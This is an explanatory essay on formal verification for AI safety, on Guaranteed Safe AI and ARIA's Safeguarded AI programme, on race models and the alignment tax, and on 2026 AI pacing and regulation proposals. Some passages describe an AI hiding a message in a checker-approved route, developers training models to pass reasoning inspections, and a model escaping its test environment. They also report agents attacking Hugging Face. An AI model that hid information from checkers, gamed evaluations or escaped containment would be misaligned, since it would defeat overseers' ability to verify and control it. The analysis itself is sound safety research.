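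Software rarely has a specification as clear as the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

In one example from Anthropic's project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The proof could not show that the interpreter behaves like the standard version of Python that people use. That could only be tested, so the team ran both on more than 1.7 million random programs. They agreed on 99.95% of the programs, and the remaining disagreements, about 850, were all known edge cases.

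The model of the machine can be wrong too. A project to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching, found 11 bugs in xv6, as well as one in the formal model of the RISC-V processor and one in the tool that translated that model into Lean. Partial verification is also easy to mistake for complete verification. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in a system for proving that programs ran correctly. Formal verification had established strong security properties for certain parts of that system. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

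Language models can also help write specifications. ScienceToStartup summarises an evaluation in which Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of a set of programming problems, although the benchmark's comparison with a reference version accepted 81.3%. These problems have a known right answer. If a user has not decided what a program should do in some situation, there is no reference version to compare with. A model that writes both the specification and the program can also make the same mistake in each.

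### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this strategy from software to the physical world. Their Guaranteed Safe AI has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions could affect its surroundings, including what people do not know about those surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which outcomes in that model are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of failure, that the AI's actions meet the specification in the model. Other people must be able to check this evidence.

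Suppose an AI controls the gates of a reservoir that holds 8 million cubic metres of water and can hold 10 million. In the world model, at most 120,000 cubic metres flow in per hour. The specification is that the reservoir never overflows. The AI proposes releasing 50,000 cubic metres an hour for the next 24 hours. The water can then rise by at most 70,000 cubic metres an hour, or 1.68 million in total, so the reservoir never holds more than 9.68 million. A simple checker can approve the plan without any information about how the AI arrived at it.

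The world model gives only a limit on the inflow, which is much easier to get right than a forecast. Specialists call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows everything that can really happen, along with some things that cannot. The drawback is lost performance. In a dry week the AI could safely store more water, but the checker may reject the plan because the model still allows for a flood.

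The inflow limit may also be wrong, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the evidence for that limit. If, according to records, the inflow exceeds the limit on at most one day in 10,000, the chance that it does so at least once in a year could be as high as 3.65%. The people below the dam might reasonably find that risk unacceptable, even if every proof is correct.

### The critics and the replies

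Andrew Dickson argued in the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody can build an adequate model for the threats that matter most. A proof is about symbols, and someone has to show that the symbols match the world. Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. To prove that it could never make a dangerous virus, engineers would have to predict what each sequence does in a human body, which Dickson thought would require simulating the body molecule by molecule. They would also need a formal definition of harm, which nobody has.

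Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI reply that the model only has to be cautious, as with the reservoir. They suggest that one could rule out infection by showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would also forbid some useful gene therapies, and it would miss sequences that are dangerous in other ways, such as the gene for a toxin. Supporters concede that the complete defence they have in mind is beyond current abilities.

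Omohundro gives a more practical reply, in which a biosafety board approves a list of sequences and the machine makes nothing else. The checker then only has to compare each request with the list, which requires no knowledge of biology. But this avoids Dickson's point about modelling rather than answering it, because the board has to judge which sequences are harmful. It also limits what the machine can make, because researchers often need new sequences, and each would have to wait for approval.

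Another critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, objects that supporters cite well-understood, closed problems to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. He also called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Supporters concede that the method doesn't suit chatbots, but say that it suits electrical grids and supply chains, and that securing software and infrastructure would still limit the damage a hostile AI could do.

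The 2026 software proofs strengthen that last argument by showing that language models can do the necessary work. They do much less to answer Dickson's objection, because rivers and human bodies have nothing comparable to a processor's manual, which specifies exactly what each instruction should do.

An opaque AI system could also hide information in an answer that passes the check. Suppose an AI plans a van's route to ten addresses, and any order is acceptable as long as the total distance is under 100 km. If every order qualifies, there are 3,628,800 valid answers, and by choosing among them the AI could send a hidden message of about 21 bits to another system. Supporters propose that the AI also prove its answer is the only valid one. It could then only give that answer or decline, which leaves at most one bit. To make the answer unique, the specification could require the valid route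 that comes first alphabetically. Uniqueness would be hard to require of software, where infinitely many programs can meet the same specification.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build such a system is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, sets out its aim of using leading AI models to help build a "gatekeeper" that lets an autonomous system operate only within agreed limits. The document divides the work into three areas, each meant to refute a common objection:

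| Objection | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|
| Nobody can specify safety in the real world | A language in which specialists can write models of their own field, with a proof checker |
| A system that provably meets such a specification would not be competitive | A trained controller, tested in simulation, that has proven limits on risk and outperforms uncertified rivals |
| Nobody would use it | A working deployment in a real organisation |

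The programme was to end with at least one demonstration in a narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials, where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

The plan allows controllers to be neural networks, but the world model must meet its strictest readability requirement. Every proof depends on that model, so people have to audit it, and it must be in a language they can understand. Language models would draft it, with specialists supervising. Even NET-VISA's narrow model took many years to gain acceptance, which suggests how demanding this is.

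Dalrymple revised the plan after consulting other researchers. The teams working on applications would start earlier, so that their needs could shape the tools, and a single organisation would do the machine-learning work instead of several. The most important technical change was to accept weaker evidence. The first version required sound limits on the probability of failure. The second also allows estimates that are guaranteed to become correct only in the long run, provided that training includes a search for cases where they fail. Such estimates are easier to produce, but, as with Markov chain Monte Carlo, nobody can be sure that a particular run has lasted long enough. A checker might therefore accept some bad estimates.

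The programme's results therefore have to be judged against three separate standards. A better modelling language would answer only the first objection, and a successful simulation would not show that the simulated grid resembled the real one. Only a deployment that ran for a long time within its stated risk would be strong evidence against Dickson.

### Assured guards around a learned part

Bloomfield and Rushby ask for less than Dalrymple and colleagues. They recommend several layers of guards around a learned part, including some that engineers can assure by conventional means, so that an accident requires several failures at once.

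One such design, the simplex architecture, pairs an advanced controller with a simple backup. The guard only has to confirm, at each moment, that the backup could still prevent an accident, so it does not have to prove that the advanced controller drives well.

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, and the guard makes a decision every half second. In the worst case, the network accelerates by 2 metres per second every second until the next decision. The car then covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second, from which it needs 21² / (2 × 5) = 44.1 metres to stop. The guard can therefore leave the network in control whenever the nearest obstacle is stationary and more than 54.35 metres ahead. Otherwise it applies the brakes. Engineers can prove that this rule prevents a collision with that obstacle, whatever the network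 does.

The proof assumes that the brakes work and that the measured distance is correct. Measuring the distance to a wall is fairly easy, but spotting a child about to step into the road usually takes another network. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest relying less on any one such network, for example by combining different methods of perception and restricting each to narrow conditions.

How much this helps depends on whether the methods fail together. If a camera system and a laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. But if a tenth of the camera's misses happen in heavy snow that also blinds the scanner, both fail at least once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Engineers can only estimate that overlap from road tests.

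The backup also needs a safe action to take. A car can usually stop, and a reservoir can open its gates if a sensor shows that the inflow has exceeded the model's limit, but a surgical robot halfway through an operation may have no safe option that a simple program could carry out.

### Which outputs can be checked

Checking works best when someone can state what a good answer is, the checker has all the information it needs, and checking takes much less effort than finding the answer. Few tasks fully meet all three conditions, so it is more useful to ask which part of a task a checker can cover.

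| Task | What a checker can confirm | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Every step follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Writing a software library | It never crashes on inputs up to a given size | Whether it does what its users need |
| Controlling a reservoir | It cannot overflow if the inflow stays within a limit | Whether the inflow will stay within the limit |
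| Preparing a tax return | The calculation follows the statutes | Whether the facts are true and complete |
| Giving medical advice | The dose is within published limits | Whether this patient should take the drug |
| Running a company's purchasing | Spending stays within the budget | Whether the purchases are wise or honest |

Advice is hard to check mainly because there is often no agreed standard for it. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may not know for years whether the answer was good, and may never know what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Advice also works by changing what a person believes. A checker could confirm each factual statement in an answer and still miss that the model chose those facts to manipulate the reader.

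When an AI agent can take open-ended actions, a conventional program can easily stop it from spending more than £300 or opening files outside one folder. Developers should use such limits because they hold whatever the agent intends. But an agent that may send e-mail can harass or deceive people without breaking either limit. Requiring a person to approve every message would prevent some of this, but it would also use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

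For these tasks, people have to test and monitor the model itself, or keep it away from decisions where a mistake would be serious. Proofs are much more practical in programming, where a coding agent can submit one with each change. A developer can require proofs of the properties that matter most, such as that no change lets one customer read another's data, but the developer still has to think of those properties.

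## Whether restricted systems can survive competition

A developer that insists on proofs, readable parts or readable reasoning takes on burdens that its rivals can avoid. If these are too heavy, customers and investors will go to the rivals, and the safer design won't be in use when something goes wrong. Pachocki describes this pressure from inside OpenAI. He says the company concentrated on scaling because its researchers believed nothing else would keep them at the frontier, and he now gives the same reason for automating AI research. He adds that this does not make a great acceleration the right choice for the field as a whole.

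### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what developers give up to make an AI system safe. LessWrong's *alignment tax*, an encyclopedia entry, counts extra development time, computing and money, as well as lost performance. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version. At the other extreme, the safe version performs so badly that it is useless. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Capability lost by restricting how a system may be built is one kind of alignment tax.

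According to EA Forum's *alignment tax*, Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to accept the alignment tax and reducing it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) favours reducing it by improving the performance of safe designs. Its example is agents that explain their reasoning in readable form but work more slowly, and it recommends measuring such losses on realistic tasks. The performance loss developers will tolerate depends on what their rivals do and how much everyone stands to lose.

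### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers are in a race, and each chooses whether to restrict its design. The winner gains 100, and each developer loses 100 if there is a disaster. The probability of disaster is 5% if a restricted system wins and 30% if an unrestricted one does. If both developers make the same choice, each wins half the time. Otherwise, the unrestricted system wins 80% of the time.

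If only one developer restricts, the probability of disaster is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25, so each expects to lose 25. The unrestricted developer's payoff is 80 − 25 = 55, and the restricted developer's is 20 − 25 = −5. The table gives one developer's payoff for each pair of choices.

| | Rival restricts | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restricts | 45 | −5 |
| Developer does not | 55 | 20 |

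Each developer does better without the restriction, whatever the other does. Both therefore abandon it and get 20 each, although each would have got 45 if both had kept it.

Now suppose the unrestricted system wins only 55% of the time. If its rival keeps the restriction, a developer gets 45 by keeping it too and 36.25 by abandoning it. If its rival abandons the restriction, the developer gets 26.25 by keeping it and 20 by abandoning it. Each developer does better by keeping the restriction whatever its rival does, so both keep it.

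To find where the outcome changes, let *w* be the unrestricted system's chance of beating the restricted one. When the two developers choose differently, each loses 5 + 25*w* on average from a disaster.

- If the rival restricts, abandoning the restriction is worth 100*w* − (5 + 25*w*) = 75*w* − 5. This is more than 45 when *w* is above 50/75, or about 0.67.
- If the rival does not restrict, keeping the restriction is worth 100(1 − *w*) − (5 + 25*w*) = 95 − 125*w*. This is more than 20 when *w* is below 75/125, or 0.60.

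Between 0.60 and 0.67, each developer does best by copying the other, so a believable promise could keep both restricted. Above 0.67, a promise is not enough because each would gain by breaking it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar middle zone in a model where two firms keep adjusting their speed. Both racing and holding back are stable at intermediate levels of danger, but at low levels the two firms cannot both keep holding back.

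A restriction can cross both thresholds as unrestricted technology improves. In three years, the expected score of Stockfish's neural network against the hand-written version rose from 63% to about 81%. Chess programmers do not risk a disaster, but a restriction that AI developers could accept today might put them too far behind competitors just as quickly.

These results depend on several assumptions, including that the winner keeps its prize even after a disaster. If a disaster wiped out the prize as well, then at *w* = 0.8 a developer that was the only one to abandon the restriction would get 31, while keeping it would bring 42.5, so two restricted developers would stay restricted. The results also depend on how much the restriction reduces the risk of disaster. If it lowered the probability only from 0.30 to 0.25, developers would abandon it once *w* passed about 0.53. A restriction that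 makes little verification possible therefore survives only if it barely lowers a developer's chance of winning.

The developers must also agree about the danger, because one that believes unrestricted systems are just as safe will give up the restriction for any advantage. The game leaves out everyone else's losses, which in a real disaster could be far larger than the developers' own.

### Published race models

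*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which each team chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and *μ*. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to the team's safety level. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where teams don't care who succeeds, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

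Suppose *n* teams all choose safety level *s*, and no team knows any team's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases lowering its safety adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that value is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

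With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, teams in a two-team race each choose a safety level of 0.5, while teams in a five-team race each choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. With *μ* = 2, two teams choose full safety. A high *μ* means that skimping on safety brings little advantage compared with skill, so the alignment tax is low. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards technologies where taking risks brings little advantage.

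They also found that information can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give a risk of zero when nobody knows anyone's skill, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when everyone knows everyone's. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. This is a problem for inspections, which could reveal how close the race is as well as whether anyone is breaking the rules.

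When safety becomes easier to achieve, developers may use the improvement to take more risk for more performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes this effect, called risk compensation, which Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues studied. Competition can make it strong enough to cancel the whole benefit, except when a developer is already so close to the limits of performance that going further is impractical. Small reductions in the alignment tax may therefore achieve nothing, while a reduction large enough to bring developers to that limit makes systems safer.

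*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) expresses the tax as a number, *θ*, which sets how quickly safety becomes more expensive as performance rises. If *θ* is 0.5, a system that performs 10% better is about 5% less safe for the same spending on safety.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three companies, from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, the companies spend half their computing on making models more capable, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. The best rule that binds all three equally would extend the race to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If one company adopted that pace alone, its rivals would reduce the share of computing they spend on capabilities only from 50% to 35%, and the risk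 would still be 57%.

Risk compensation occurs here too. If every company had to raise the share of its computing used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the companies would also raise the share used for capability from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also controlled speed.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from another group's scenario, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would spend half their computing on capability. If the danger at full speed is 25%, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%. If the danger at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of competition in the model produces the assumed race. The more dependable result is that restraint by one company achieves much less than the same restraint by all.

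### What developers did in 2026

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reports that many of the researchers alarmed by Astra's design mainly feared that other companies would copy its looped layers and extend them until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

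Commercial pressure makes this fear reasonable. Business customers were complaining about their AI bills, and looping uses less computing power. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy by training their own models on it. But the fear was a prediction, and it does not establish that rivals followed.

Some evidence suggests that a leading company will accept a loss for safety. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September its CEO, Sam Altman, said that slowing down would be worth the cost, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes a November essay in which Altman and his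 co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost".

The essay names no outsider who verified the pause. OpenAI also kept competing. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the training figures OpenAI published in November included GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model. The pause suggests that a company in a strong position can withstand a temporary delay. A design restriction would be a heavier burden, because it would lower performance for as long as it applied.

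### Working around a limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that companies agree to stop together at limits defined partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. No company would cross the first limit until its ability to monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose between two equally likely ones. The Rupture Brief puts the perplexity of OpenAI's models at about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and about 2.1 when they began solving open problems in mathematics.

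Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea but objected that perplexity misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining result but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

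Kaplan expects that if companies face a limit on how low a model's perplexity can go, they will work more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. A company could also easily evade the limit by making its model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model.

The history supports his first point. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all the progress came from later training. A perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level would therefore have prevented little of that progress. But Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone, and Kaplan would use it alongside measures of finished models' capability, their ability to evade monitoring and their contribution to AI research.

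Developers could work around a design restriction in the same way. A ban on looped layers would still allow Prefix Sliding, which Kahn describes as discarding many of a model's intermediate reasoning tokens. It would also allow better pretraining, which lets models do more without writing anything down. A ban on all opaque components would leave far fewer workarounds, but it would also reduce capability far more. Lawmakers who choose a narrow rule because it reduces capability less should therefore expect to extend it.

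### Rules on design and rules on speed

Most proposals debated in 2026 would not restrict how AI systems are designed. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing capabilities so that safety research can catch up. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he asked for laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. According to Gan, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, commits them to internal controls and outside audits but has no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

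In December, the news site Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet* described three proposals before the US Congress, none of them law. All three would let the government block dangerous models.

| Measure | Restricts designs? | Restricts speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's standard for readable reasoning | Yes | Only indirectly |
| OpenAI's pause | No | Yes, for one company |
| Pachocki's common limits | No | Yes, until monitoring improves |
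| Amodei's November plan | Not directly | Yes |
| White House Accord | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Not directly | Only by blocking dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Not directly | Yes, by requiring approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Not directly | Yes, if the government sets limits on growth in capability |

Like Russell's red lines, a power to block models could in practice restrict how they are built, if regulators refused to approve any system that nobody could verify.

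*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In this model, a low safety minimum can make the final system less safe than having no rule, because it gives the developer a way to cut its own costs. Regulating the developer and the specialists together avoids this.

Companies that agree on limits without a law also take a legal risk. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement between competitors. Fear of such suits could stop developers from exchanging promises even in the middle zone of the two-developer game, where promises would be enough.

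Gan points out that US officials judge some joint work on standards by a "rule of reason", which weighs its benefits against its harm to competition. A shared technical standard for readable reasoning might pass that test more easily than an agreement to slow down, since industries often set technical standards together. Plaintiffs could still argue that the standard kept cheaper designs off the market. If a law imposed the standard, the companies would not need to agree on one.

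### Buyers who pay for verification

The two-developer game assumes that customers care only about performance. Suppose instead that buyers or a government pay a bonus to any developer with a restricted system, and that the unrestricted system still wins 80% of the time. A bonus above 10 keeps two restricted developers from abandoning the restriction. With a bonus above 25, each developer restricts its own system regardless of what the other does.

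Airlines cannot fly passengers in an airliner that regulators have not certified, so manufacturers cannot win customers with an unverified design, however well it flies. Because every manufacturer has to meet the same standard, none loses business by meeting it. Regulators of medical devices also require evidence before a product goes on sale. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* adds that consumers are unlikely to buy self-driving cars that are unsafe or perform poorly. Verifiable systems have a good chance in markets like these, even if unrestricted ones perform better.

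General AI models are harder to see as such a market. Passengers in an unsafe car are in danger, but much of the harm from an AI agent may fall on people who never bought it, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Buyers will pay to protect themselves but have little reason to pay to protect others. The draft SAFE AI Act would reduce this problem by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In the game, this liability would raise a developer's cost from a disaster, but only up to what the developer could pay.

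Certification before sale also does not cover models that a company uses only internally. Kahn reports that by August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents. A company could sell a restricted model, keep an unrestricted one for its own research, and still gain much of the advantage the rule was meant to remove.

### Whether outsiders could check a design rule

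Any agreement depends on companies being able to tell whether their rivals are keeping it. In the *Racing to Ruin* (2026) model, firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they cannot reliably observe whether their rivals have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out, hoping its rivals will give up first.

Imperfect detection can be enough to deter cheating. Suppose both developers in the game have agreed to restrict, with *w* at 0.8. Secretly breaking the agreement raises a developer's payoff from 45 to 55, but if the other finds out in time to abandon the restriction too, the cheater gets only 20. If the probability of being found out in time is *q*, the expected payoff from cheating is 55 − 35*q*, which is less than 45 once *q* is above about 0.29. Discovery must come before the race ends, because the rival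 cannot respond afterwards.

Pachocki's perplexity limit would be difficult to check as it stands, because each company measures its models on its own private code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models have the same total uncertainty, 120 units, when predicting a passage. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, they score 0.92 and 0.71 per token, and the second looks better only because it uses more tokens. Measuring uncertainty per character would remove the difference, and an auditor could keep the test text secret from every company.

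Some design rules are easier to check than that. An inspector who can read a model's code can see whether it contains a trained network or loops its layers, and can calculate a limit on its opaque serial depth. A rule against training on a model's written reasoning is harder to check, because the inspector needs complete training records. To enforce a rule that the reasoning must be informative, inspectors would have to test the finished model, and a developer might train it to do well on the tests.

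All of this requires access that outsiders do not have. OpenAI's public statements do not even make clear whether Astra loops. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's post includes evaluators who work inside the companies. They could settle that question by reading the code, provided they could also confirm that the company was running the model it had shown them.
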